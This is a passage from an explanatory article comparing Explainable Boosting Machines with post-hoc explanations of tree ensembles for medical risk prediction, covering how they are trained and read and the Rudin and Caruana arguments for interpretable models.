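# Explainable Boosting Machines compared with explaining black-box tree ensembles, and the case for interpretable models in medicine

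## Tree ensembles, additive models and two ways to understand a prediction

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a machine-learning model for tabular data, such as a table with one patient per row and one measurement per column. It predicts by adding up values from one learned curve for each column and a few maps for pairs of columns, all of which people can inspect directly. The more common choice for such data is a tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, often hundreds, into a model that nobody can read as a whole. To understand an ensemble's predictions, analysts run a separate explanation method on it afterwards, most often SHAP. Researchers disagree about which approach is better, and much of the argument is about medicine.

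A hospital might have a table of past patients, with columns for age, blood pressure, laboratory results and so on, and a last column recording whether each patient died within 30 days. The staff want a program that takes a new patient's row and returns a risk, and they want to be able to examine how it calculates that risk. Programs that predict patient outcomes are common. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the US government's health-technology office, ASTP, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) reported that 71% of the hospitals surveyed used predictive AI inside their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was predicting how inpatients would fare, and half of the hospitals with such tools had developed at least some of them in-house.

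### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a row, such as whether the patient is over 60 and, if so, whether one side of the body is paralysed. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction, typically the share of past patients on that path who had the outcome. A training program builds the tree by searching at each branch for the feature (the column) and cut-off that best separate the outcomes.

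People can follow a small decision tree by hand, and they can do the same with a closely related model, a short list of if-then rules. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The seven-line list comes from the records of 12,586 patients. A patient over 60 with paralysis on one side gets a one-year stroke risk of 58.9%. A patient with none of the medical conditions on the list gets 4.6% if aged 70 or under and 8.7% if older.

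Single trees are often inaccurate. Every split divides the data, so the lower branches rest on few patients, and a slightly different set of patients can produce a different tree. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes one of the two standard remedies. The program draws a new training set from the original rows at random with replacement, so some patients appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. It grows a large tree on that sample, considering only a small random group of features at each split, and repeats the process a hundred times or more. For a yes-or-no outcome, the forest predicts the class that most trees predict, and for a number, it predicts the average of the trees' predictions.

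Averaging helps to the extent that the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved that, for numerical outcomes and trees that are each right on average, the forest's squared error is at most the average error of its trees multiplied by the correlation between their errors. If that correlation is 0.5, the forest has at most half the average error of its trees. This is why randomness improves the forest even though it makes each tree a little worse. On a diabetes table of 768 people, the individual trees misclassified 33.1% and the forest 24.2%. This comparison probably overstates the forest's advantage, because the trees were deliberately randomized and a carefully pruned single tree might well have misclassified fewer than 33.1%.

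Gradient boosting, the other remedy, builds small trees in sequence, each one aimed at the errors that remain. Friedman (1999), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, described the general method. Suppose the task is to predict length of stay and the average is 5 days. The program starts by predicting 5 for everyone, so a patient who stayed 9 days has an error of +4. It fits a small tree to these errors, and that patient might land in a leaf where the average error is +3. The program adds only a fraction of this, say a tenth. The prediction becomes 5.3, the remaining error is 3.7, and the next tree goes to work on that. In symbols, with *F* for the running prediction, *h* for the new tree and ν for the fraction:

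F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · h_m(x)

Adding only a small fraction of each tree works better but requires more trees. In one of Friedman's simulations, with 5,000 rows, adding each tree in full gave the best result after 15 trees, with an error 0.48 times that of the best constant guess. Adding 6% of each tree reduced the error to 0.32 times that of the best constant guess, but required 326 trees.

Each tree in that simulation had 11 leaves, so the better model has 3,586 leaves. A new row falls into one leaf in each of the 326 trees, and the prediction is the starting value plus the scaled sum of those leaves' values. A reader can follow any one tree, but a feature such as age might appear in a hundred of them, with a different cut-off each time and below different earlier splits, so there is no single place in the model to look up what age does. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" to simple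 interpretation, and the same is true of boosted trees of this size.

The exception is a boosted model in which every tree has two leaves, and so splits only once, on one feature. Adding together all the trees that split on age gives a single step-shaped curve for age, and the same works for every other feature. Friedman noted that such a model is purely additive, and that a tree with *L* leaves can combine at most *L* − 1 features. Larger trees therefore allow interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In Friedman's example, a model of the titanium content of garnets, gallium made very little difference to the prediction where zirconium was lowest, and increasingly more as zirconium rose. Separate curves for gallium and zirconium cannot reproduce this pattern. An EBM gets its curves by boosting on one feature at a time, and adds maps for selected pairs of features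 to capture such interactions.

### Logistic regression and the generalized additive model

The additive form is older than boosting. Its simplest version for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, the *x*'s are the patient's features, and training estimates the β's from the data. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds, so the left-hand side is the log-odds, also called the risk score. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts a score back into a probability.

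A risk of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and a score of about −2.2. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises the risk from 10% to 23%. For a patient at 50%, whose score is 0, the same addition raises the risk to 73%. In every model in this family, including EBMs, the effect of a fixed log-odds term on the probability therefore depends on the patient's starting risk.

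The model uses the log-odds scale, despite its awkwardness, because a sum can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, give another reason that matters in medicine. On this scale, a population's background risk enters only as a constant, and the other terms describe what raises or lowers a patient's risk relative to it.

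What logistic regression cannot do, unless the analyst adds extra terms by hand, is bend. Its coefficient for age adds the same amount per year at 30 as at 80. Body temperature is worse, since both very low and very high values are dangerous and no straight line can express that. Hastie and Tibshirani replaced each straight line with a curve whose shape comes from the data. (Hastie (1983), in *Non-Parametric Logistic Regression*, had already stated the version for yes-or-no outcomes.)

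log( p / (1 − p) ) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₖ(xₖ)

This is a generalized additive model, or GAM, and each *s* is a curve called a shape function. The program estimates the curves one feature at a time. It holds the other curves fixed, subtracts their contributions, and fits a smooth curve relating what is left to that feature. It cycles through the features until the fit stops improving. Each curve averages zero over the data, so the constant sets the baseline.

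A trained GAM makes a prediction by adding a constant and each feature's contribution, so a reader can see every number that went into the result. Suppose the constant is −2.2, and a patient's age contributes +0.8, blood pressure +0.3 and sodium −0.1. The score is −1.2, which corresponds to a risk of 23%.

Hastie and Tibshirani tried the method on 306 women and men who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970, predicting who would survive five years from age, year of operation and the number of armpit lymph nodes containing cancer. Straight lines for all three features accounted for 7% of the deviance, a measure of misfit. Curves accounted for 13% but used about twice as many effective parameters. The curve for lymph nodes closely followed a logarithm that earlier analysts had chosen after studying plots by hand. The improvement suggests that the straight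 lines missed part of the pattern, but both percentages measure fit to the same patients used to fit the models, so they don't establish that the GAM would predict better for new patients.

### Measuring whether a risk model is any good

Comparisons of these models often report the AUC, or C-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it as the share of pairs, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it. For example, if two patients who died had predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three who lived had 20%, 10% and 5%, there are six pairs. The model ranks every pair correctly except 15% against 20%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

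Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match actual event rates. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients, about ten of them should have the outcome. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* formally defines calibration as the condition that, for every *r*, the probability of the outcome among patients with predicted risk *r* is *r*. Analysts check this by sorting patients into groups with similar predictions, often ten groups of equal size, and comparing each group's average prediction with its actual event rate.

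A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If all five predictions in the example above were halved, the ranking would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.83, but a patient whose predicted risk was 40% would now get 20%. A doctor who operates only when the risk of death is below some threshold would be badly misled. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, notes that machine-learning studies in medicine leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure. A higher AUC in a published comparison is therefore not enough to show that a model is fit to use on patients.

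### Inherent interpretability and post-hoc explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a "black box" if it is proprietary or too complicated for a person to comprehend. A large tree ensemble is a black box because it is too complicated, even if its owner publishes every split. An inherently interpretable, or glass-box, model has a restricted form that lets people see how it computes its predictions.

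Models can be interpretable to different degrees. Murdoch and colleagues reserve "simulatable" for models that a person can run from start to finish in their head, such as the seven-line stroke list. They class GAMs as "modular", a weaker property that means a reader can interpret each part separately. In a GAM with 46 features, for example, a doctor can study any one curve but can't keep all 46 in mind at once. Rudin also describes interpretability as a spectrum, and cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at a time.

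Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to describe how a trained model behaves, without changing the model's form. Breiman introduced an early method of this kind along with the random forest. For each tree, it shuffles the values of one feature in the rows that the tree did not train on, then measures how many more predictions are wrong. In the diabetes data, shuffling feature 2 increased the error by far the most, followed by feature 8. SHAP explains the prediction for an individual patient by dividing it among the features.

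Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an explanation matches the model. Other authors call the second faithfulness. A post-hoc method cannot lower predictive accuracy, since the model is already finished, but its explanation may be wrong. A glass-box model's description is the computation itself, but the model's restricted form may reduce predictive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues think it sometimes does, when the underlying relationships are complex. Rudin argues that on tabular data with meaningful features the difference is often insignificant. Much of the dispute over EBMs and explained ensembles is about how large these two losses of accuracy are in practice.

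Both approaches explain a model rather than the world, and Breiman's diabetes example shows how easily the two get confused. After the shuffling test had ranked feature 8 second, Breiman trained new forests on chosen features only. Feature 2 alone gave an error of 29.7%. Adding feature 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 instead, which had ranked lower, brought it to 26.4%. Feature 8 carried some of the same information as feature 2. The test correctly showed that the original forest depended on feature 8, but it would have been wrong to conclude that feature 8 held a lot of independent information about diabetes.

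Explaining a model's prediction does not by itself show what causes the outcome. If doctors give a certain antibiotic mainly to the sickest patients, an accurate model may well assign a higher risk to those who receive it. A GAM will show this as a positive term, and SHAP may report it as a positive contribution. Both could describe the model correctly without giving doctors a reason to withhold the drug.

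All of this assumes that each column of data means something to the person reading the model. A kidney specialist can judge whether a curve for creatinine, a waste product in the blood, is plausible, but would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel in a chest scan. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have major performance advantages in computer vision, where interpretability is also much harder to define. The comparison between EBMs and tree ensembles therefore covers tabular data. It includes images and free-text notes only once someone has turned them into named columns, such as the diameter of a tumour.

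## How an Explainable Boosting Machine is trained and read

An EBM is a generalized additive model whose curves come from boosted trees, with maps added for some pairs of features. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, named this form GA2M, for generalized additive models plus interactions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. The link function *g* converts it to the scale on which the terms are added, which is the log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes. For ordinary numerical outcomes, *g* leaves it unchanged. β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a shape function, and each fᵢⱼ is a map with a value for every combination of two features' values. The second sum covers only the pairs that the program selects.

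Two features can appear together in a formula without interacting in this sense. Lou and colleagues give the example F = log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), so one curve for x₁ and one for x₃ reproduce it exactly. No two separate curves add up to x₂x₃, so that term needs a map of both features together. People can still read this map, usually drawn as a heat map with one feature on each axis, but an effect of three features is harder to picture.

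The standard EBM program is part of InterpretML, an open-source Python package that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *InterpretML* (2019). According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, the package has accepted terms with three or more features since November 2022, but only if the user specifies them.

### Why the curves come from small trees

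Statisticians often fit GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) tested whether trees would do better. They built each curve from a spline, a single tree or a combination of trees. They fitted the models by least squares, gradient boosting or backfitting, which is Hastie and Tibshirani's method of refitting one curve at a time. They compared the models on five real datasets with numerical outcomes and six with yes-or-no outcomes.

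Boosting with trees of two to four leaves performed best, provided each boosting step averaged many trees grown on random resamples of the data. Choosing the number of leaves for each dataset by validation gave errors about 5% lower on average than using splines.

Tree size mattered more than the choice between splines and trees. On a dataset of multi-user computer activity, splines had an error of 2.81, compared with 2.68 for boosting with single two-leaf trees and 7.07 with single sixteen-leaf trees. To find out why, Lou and colleagues trained each kind of model on ten random subsamples. The spline models hardly changed between subsamples but sometimes missed real structure, while models with large trees changed a great deal. Small trees largely avoided both problems. Trees also produce curves with sudden steps, which are plausible in medicine because staff often give a treatment only above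 a fixed threshold.

The 5% is an average, and results varied widely between datasets. With three-leaf trees, the error rate of a spam filter fell from 6.4% to 4.9%, but on the other five datasets with yes-or-no outcomes the relative improvement was only 1% to 3%. On a dataset of music recordings, the splines were slightly more accurate. EBMs use boosting because backfitting worked poorly with trees on yes-or-no outcomes, where some runs never converged.

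### Training the curves

The program first sorts each feature's values into bins, with about the same number of patients in each. It can then look for cut-offs between bins instead of between individual values, which saves time and memory.

Training starts from a constant prediction. The program grows a very small tree on one feature alone, adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. By default the tree has two leaves, so it splits the feature at a single cut-off.

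Suppose the task is to predict the cost of a hospital stay, and the program is fitting the tree for age. It finds that a cut at 70 separates the current errors best. Stays for patients over 70 cost on average $5,000 more than the model currently predicts, and stays for everyone else cost $3,000 less. With a learning rate of 0.04, the program raises the age curve by $200 for patients over 70 and lowers it by $120 for the rest. If a 75-year-old's stay cost $9,000 more than predicted, the error is now $8,800. The program then fits the tree for the next feature, perhaps the number of diagnoses, to the remaining errors.

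If 70 remained the best cut and no other feature accounted for any of the gap, the gap of 5 would shrink by 4% in each round and fall below 0.1 after 100 rounds. In practice, later trees cut age at other values, so the curve gains many steps, and other features account for part of the gap.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is the outcome *y* (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability *p*, and the program has to convert it into a change in log-odds. In the 2012 procedure, the full change for a leaf is Σ(y − p) / Σp(1 − p). If a leaf contains 100 patients, each with a predicted risk of 10%, and 15 of them died, the full change is 5/9, or about 0.56. A learning rate of 0.015 reduces the step to 0.008.

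According to Nori and colleagues, the low learning rate makes the order of the features irrelevant, and the cycling reduces problems with features that carry overlapping information. In the extreme case, two columns are identical and either could explain a gap of 5. At a learning rate of 1, the first column would close the whole gap and the second column's curve would stay flat, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the second column was unrelated to the outcome. At 0.04, the first column closes 0.2 of the gap, the second closes 4% of the remaining 4.8, and so on. They end up splitting the gap almost equally, 2.55 to 2.45.

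Too many rounds of training would fit the curves to chance patterns in the training data. The program therefore holds back 15% of the patients, checks its predictions on them as it trains, and stops when the predictions no longer improve.

The program then repeats the whole procedure with different random selections of held-back patients and averages the resulting models. InterpretML calls these repetitions outer bags. A random forest is also an average of many models, but an average of additive models is still additive. The program can therefore average all the age curves into one, and do the same for blood pressure, and the resulting curves represent the averaged model exactly.

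### Ranking the pairs with FAST

When the curves are finished, the program freezes them and looks for pairs of features that could explain the remaining errors. A table with 46 features has 1,035 pairs, and fitting a proper map for each would take too long. FAST, which Lou and colleagues introduced in 2013, scores each pair with a crude substitute for the map. It makes one cut on each of the two features, which divides the patients into four groups, and predicts the average error within each group. It tries all combinations of cuts and keeps the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors. FAST then ranks the pairs by this sum, smallest first.

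Suppose there are 400 patients, 100 in each of four groups. The remaining errors average +2 for young patients with cancer, −2 for young patients without it, −2 for old patients with cancer and +2 for old patients without it. The errors average zero among the young and among the old, so changing the age curve would not help, and the same is true for cancer. The four-group predictor does reduce the squared error. The reduction is found by squaring each group's total error, dividing by the number of patients in the group, and adding the four results, which gives 4 × 200²/100, or 1,600.

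FAST needs little computation because it goes through the data once per pair of features, not once for each combination of cuts. That pass records the total error and the number of patients in each cell of a grid, and running sums over the grid then give the four group totals for any two cuts. With *N* rows and *b* bins per feature, the work for one pair is proportional to N + b². Lou and colleagues used 8 bins, which leaves 49 useful combinations of cuts to check. On a simulated table of 10,000 rows and ten features, ranking all the pairs took less than a second, after about ten seconds of fitting the curves. Grove, probably the most accurate alternative at the time, took almost a week.

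This crude score can miss real interactions. The simulated table had eleven true pairs. FAST ranked ten of them at the top but put a false pair above the eleventh, whose effect was so weak that its pattern of errors looked no stronger than noise. The problem gets worse with more features. In simulations with 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, FAST needed at least a million rows, more comparable patients than most hospitals have, to reach an average precision above 0.7 (1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one).

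Some strong interactions can also score badly because of their shape. If the errors alternate between positive and negative like a four-by-four checkerboard, with equal numbers of patients in each square, one cut on each feature divides the board into four blocks, and most of the pattern cancels out within them. Even the best pair of cuts captures only a ninth of the possible reduction in squared error.

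FAST also picks up false pairs when features are correlated. Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant feature correlate at 0.95 with one that had a true interaction, and the irrelevant feature's pair could then become a candidate. This did limited harm, because the false pair's weight fell quickly once the program fitted maps for all the candidates together. A true pair that FAST ranks too low can't be corrected this way, because the program never fits a map for it. A doctor who suspects an interaction can avoid this omission by naming the pair in advance.

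### Fitting the maps

Caruana explains in *Explanation & Interpretability* that, for the selected pairs, the program runs the same kind of boosting on what the frozen curves have left unexplained. An ordinary tree's first cut would be close to random here, because the curves already capture whatever a single cut could achieve. The 2013 method instead tries every cut on one feature and, for each, finds the best cut on the other feature separately on each side. It then swaps the two features and keeps the better result. Each of these small models divides the map into four regions, and adding many of them together produces a detailed map.

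The number of pairs is partly a matter of taste. InterpretML's settings guide, *Hyperparameters*, gives a default of three times the number of features for yes-or-no outcomes and five times for numerical ones. With a yes-or-no outcome, a table with 46 features would therefore get 138 maps in addition to its 46 curves. The guide reports that 25 to 50 times the number of features works well for accuracy on numerical outcomes but produces too many pairs to interpret. So, at least for numerical outcomes, an EBM with few enough pairs for people to read may be less accurate than one with more.

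### How the software has changed since 2019

Nori and colleagues described training as a strict cycle through the features, one at a time. Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, the default has also included greedy steps, which update whichever feature would currently reduce the error most. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* reference page warns that this can change the graphs as well as the accuracy. The same release turned on smoothing rounds, which are initial, heavily regularized steps that set the basic shape of each curve.

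| Setting | Recommended in 2019 for best results | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.015 (yes-or-no), 0.04 (numerical) |
| Order of features | Fixed cycle | Ten greedy steps per cycling step |
| Smoothing rounds for curves | None | 75 (yes-or-no), 500 (numerical) |
| Outer bags | 100 | 14 |
| Inner bags (resampling within each step) | 100 | 0 |
| Maximum rounds | 5,000 | 50,000 |

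Most of the reductions save time with little downside. InterpretML reports no observable benefit from more than 14 outer bags. Inner bags help, but using 20 makes training about 20 times slower. The 2019 software also left out pairs by default. According to Ecosyste.ms, the default has included pairs since January 2021.

The greedy steps matter most to someone reading the graphs. Under current defaults, they make most of the changes to the curves, while the cycling steps mainly refresh the estimates of how useful each feature would be. In the example of two identical columns, cycling divided the credit almost equally. If one column were very slightly more informative than the other, a greedy program would tend to choose it repeatedly, because each step lowers the remaining value of both columns by about the same amount. The smoothing rounds may offset some of this. EBM graphs published before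 2024 came from a different procedure, and reproducing them requires setting the greedy ratio to 0. The overview on the project's site, InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, still gives the 2019 description.

### From thousands of trees to one table per feature

By the end of training, an EBM may contain thousands of trees for age alone. Because these trees split only on age, they add up to a single step-shaped curve. The program calculates the curve's height for each bin and stores the heights in a lookup table, which replaces the trees. For a pair of features, the table is two-dimensional.

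InterpretML's *EBM Internals* demonstrates this with a tiny model trained on three rows with two features, a country and a number. The constant is 450. The country table holds +84.55 for Fiji and −42.28 for Peru. The number table holds +42.28 below 7.5, +15.45 from 7.5 up to 8.5, and −57.72 from 8.5 upwards. The prediction for Fiji and 8.0 is 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550. The software's graphs show exactly these numbers, so they fully describe how the model treats ordinary values.

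An ordinary boosted ensemble cannot be reduced to one table per feature in this way, because its trees combine features. With 46 features and only ten bins for each, a table covering every combination would need 10⁴⁶ cells.

Missing values have their own bin, but the graphs do not display it, according to a software warning shown in the multiclass part of *EBM Internals*. To see the bin's score, users must either look it up in the stored table or recode missing values as an extreme number, such as −1000, that will appear on the graph. Laboratory results are often missing because a doctor saw no reason to order the test, so the hidden score may be important.

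### Centring, error bars and importance

An additive model can make the same predictions with different curves. For example, adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the whole blood pressure curve would leave every prediction unchanged. The program therefore shifts each curve and map so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adjusts the constant to keep the predictions the same. A value of +0.3 then means that the feature contributes 0.3 more than its average over those patients.

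Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, point out that centring lets a user delete a term without biasing the predictions. This is exactly true for numerical outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, deleting a term leaves the average log-odds unchanged but can slightly shift the average probability, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is not linear.

The software draws a band or error bars around each curve, based on how much the curve varies between outer bags. Caruana and colleagues used 100 bags for a model of death from pneumonia, and drew bars one standard deviation above and below the average. The bars measure how much the curve depends on which patients were in the training sample. The age curve dropped after 100, but the bars there were wide and few patients were older than 95, so the researchers attributed the drop to mild overfitting.

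By default, InterpretML ranks terms by the average absolute size of their contributions across the training patients. It can also report the distance between the highest and lowest points of each term's curve. Lou and colleagues used the standard deviation of the contributions in 2013. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose feature A adds 0.99 for the 1% of patients with a rare condition and subtracts 0.01 for everyone else, while feature B adds 0.1 for half the patients and subtracts 0.1 for the other half. Feature B ranks higher by average size (0.1 against about 0.02), but feature A ranks higher by the distance between highest and lowest points (1.0 against 0.2).

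| Measure | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of contribution | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest minus lowest | 1.00 | 0.20 |

By the default measure, B is five times as important as A, but for a patient with the rare condition, A matters about ten times as much as B. A doctor who looks only at the top of the default ranking could miss a rare but dangerous condition. Caruana and colleagues conclude that no single measure is best and recommend sorting by a combination.

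### A prediction worked by hand

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, of which 46 are curves and 10 are maps. The age curve is flat at about −0.25 until 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. The temperature curve is low between 36 °C and 40 °C, rises steeply above 40.5 °C, and adds a point or more above 41.5 °C.

Suppose a patient is 86 and has a temperature of 41.6 °C, and the other 54 terms cancel out. Caruana and colleagues give a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%.

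| Step | Contribution | Running score | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 0.14 |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.0 | −0.85 | 0.30 |

The last figure is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 0.30. A term's effect on the probability depends on the starting risk, so the fever raises the risk by 16 percentage points if a reader adds it after age, but by 13 if they add it straight after the baseline. An explanation in log-odds is therefore exact, while one in percentage points depends on the arbitrary order in which the reader adds the terms.

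Assuming that the other terms cancel out also leaves out part of age's own effect, so the +0.35 from the age curve is only part of what being 86 adds to or subtracts from the score. Age also appears in two of the model's published maps, one with respiration rate and one with cancer. In the cancer map, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but for patients with cancer it is highest among the youngest and declines with age. To find the full effect of age, a reader has to check every map that includes it, which is manageable with 10 maps and tedious with 138.

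### Training time and prediction speed

EBMs are slow to train because each step improves only one feature or pair by a small amount. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, found that training with the default settings took 22 seconds on a small heart-disease table, 240 seconds on a table of adult incomes, and 460 seconds on a large table of credit-card transactions. Tuning the settings cut these times to 12, 26 and 310 seconds with almost no change in AUC. The tuning search allowed at most 10 pairs and 2,000 rounds, which probably explains much of the speedup.

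EBMs take longer to train on tables with many features. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues needed two to three days on ten computers to train ten bags of a hospital readmission model on 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. The software has become much faster since then, and InterpretML's developers now say it can train on 100 million rows in several hours. For a typical hospital table, training time is unlikely to be a reason to avoid EBMs.

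To make a prediction, an EBM only has to look up one value per term and add the values together. Nori and colleagues count EBMs among the fastest models at prediction time, and the lookup tables take up little memory.

### More than two outcomes, and patients outside the data

EBMs are harder to read when there are more than two outcomes, such as discharge home, transfer to another hospital and death. Each bin then holds one score per outcome. The model adds the scores for each outcome separately. To convert the totals into probabilities, it raises *e* to each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

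An outcome's probability therefore depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose three outcomes each start with a total score of 0, which gives each a probability of 33%. One laboratory result then adds 1 to the score for transfer, 2 to the score for death and nothing to the score for discharge. The probability of transfer falls to 24% even though its score rose, so a reader who looked only at the transfer curve would wrongly conclude that the result makes transfer more likely. Software support is also more limited. *Explainable Boosting Machines* (Greenwell, 2025), the manual for an R interface, states that standard errors for predictions are not available for outcomes of this kind.

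The other limit concerns patients unlike any in the training data. The first and last bins of each feature are open-ended, so the curve stays flat beyond the most extreme training values. The pneumonia data covered ages 18 to 106, so a two-year-old would get the same age contribution as an 18-year-old, about −0.25, which is among the lowest on the curve. A category that never occurred in training contributes zero. Tree ensembles also level off beyond the data. A flat line is often safer than a straight line or a spline, which may keep rising or falling where there is no data. But the model returns a normal-looking probability without any warning, so its users have to check that a patient falls within the range of the data.

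## The case for choosing an interpretable model from the start

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University and Rich Caruana of Microsoft have made the best-known arguments for starting with an interpretable model instead of explaining an ensemble afterwards. Rudin argues that on most tabular data the ensemble is hardly more accurate, so there is little reason to accept a model nobody can read. Caruana, one of the EBM's developers, argues that accurate models learn dangerous patterns from medical records, and that doctors must find and correct these patterns before anyone uses the model. The two arguments are independent, and they favour different kinds of interpretable model.

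### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. On well-prepared tables with meaningful columns, even logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as boosted trees, and tuning one algorithm can matter more than switching to another.

Rudin's main example of the belief that interpretability reduces accuracy is a figure that DARPA, the US military's research agency, published in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. The figure shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but it contains no data and its axes have no units. Rudin also doubts that any fair experiment could produce the curve, since it would be misleading to compare a 1984 tree-building program with a 2018 neural network and then blame interpretability for the difference.

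The figure also seems to assume a fixed dataset, but analysts usually study a first model, find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the significant gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) adds that power engineers could comment on the team's logistic regression models, and their comments exposed problems in the dataset.

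This criticism shows that the figure isn't evidence of a trade-off, but a trade-off may still exist. The New York project is also a single case, and a good explanation of a boosted model might have led the engineers to some of the same corrections. Only comparisons across many datasets can show how much accuracy choosing an EBM sacrifices.

### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin next argues that if a hospital still needs a black box alongside its post-hoc explanation, the explanation must be wrong for some patients. An explanation that made the same prediction as the black box for every patient would itself be a readable model, and the hospital could use it instead.

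Rudin's argument is sound for one kind of explanation, a simpler model trained to imitate the black box. Many explanations cover much less. Suppose a hospital runs its random forest twice on the same patient, changing only the temperature from 41.6 °C to 37 °C, and the predicted risk falls from 30% to 16%. The statement "with a normal temperature, the forest would have given this patient 16%" is exactly true, but it could not replace the forest because it gives no predictions for anyone else. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being false, so the argument does not show that every post-hoc explanation is unfaithful. Researchers have to test whether SHAP's numbers describe an ensemble correctly.

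Rudin also argues that if an imitation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, nobody can trust it, because a tenth of its explanations are wrong. In practice, software can run both models on the patient in question and check whether they agree, but this doesn't show whether they agree for the same reasons. Rudin illustrates the problem with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores calculated without it. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

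*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A bank's explanation is unfaithful if it attributes a refused loan to two factors when the real reasons were different. It is incomplete if it correctly names two important factors but leaves out how the model used them and whether others mattered. The applicant cannot tell how good the explanation is.

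The strongest part of the argument is that a doctor can inspect every term of an EBM, whereas a doctor who reads a true but partial explanation of a forest does not know what it omits. In practice, this advantage depends on someone inspecting the terms. A doctor who looks at five of the 46 curves and none of the 138 maps also has a true but partial account of the model.

### Troubleshooting and outside information

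If the explanation of a black-box tree ensemble looks absurd, the fault may lie in the ensemble or in the explanation method, and hospital staff have to work out which. An absurd curve in an EBM is part of the model itself, although staff still have to find out whether it came from bad data, chance or a real pattern.

Rudin's remaining premise is that people often have relevant information that is not in the model. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to combine it with the score in some unspecified way, and many may not realise this. A doctor might learn from a patient's family about a condition missing from the record. If the model predicts a 10% risk and the doctor thinks the condition doubles the odds, the risk becomes about 18%.

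The doctor could do the same arithmetic with a forest's prediction, but it is hard to know whether the model has already counted the condition indirectly, through a drug or laboratory result that goes with it. An EBM at least shows how much each of those columns contributed. The COMPAS example, though, is partly about secrecy. Rudin believes from its documentation that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. A hospital that trains its own forest knows which columns the forest uses, so it can avoid the judge's mistake without a glass-box model.

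### Caruana's argument from treatment effects

Caruana's argument starts with how treatment affects hospital data. Suppose a condition kills 20% of patients who get ordinary care but only 5% of those who get intensive care, and that doctors have always sent these patients to intensive care. The records will then show a 5% death rate for patients with the condition. If the rate for everyone else is 10%, an accurate model will learn that the condition lowers risk.

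Testing the model on held-back patients cannot reveal the problem, because those patients also received intensive care and 5% of them died. A prediction of 5% therefore scores well, and correcting it to 20% would make the test results worse. But if the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, these patients will lose the intensive care that keeps their risk low.

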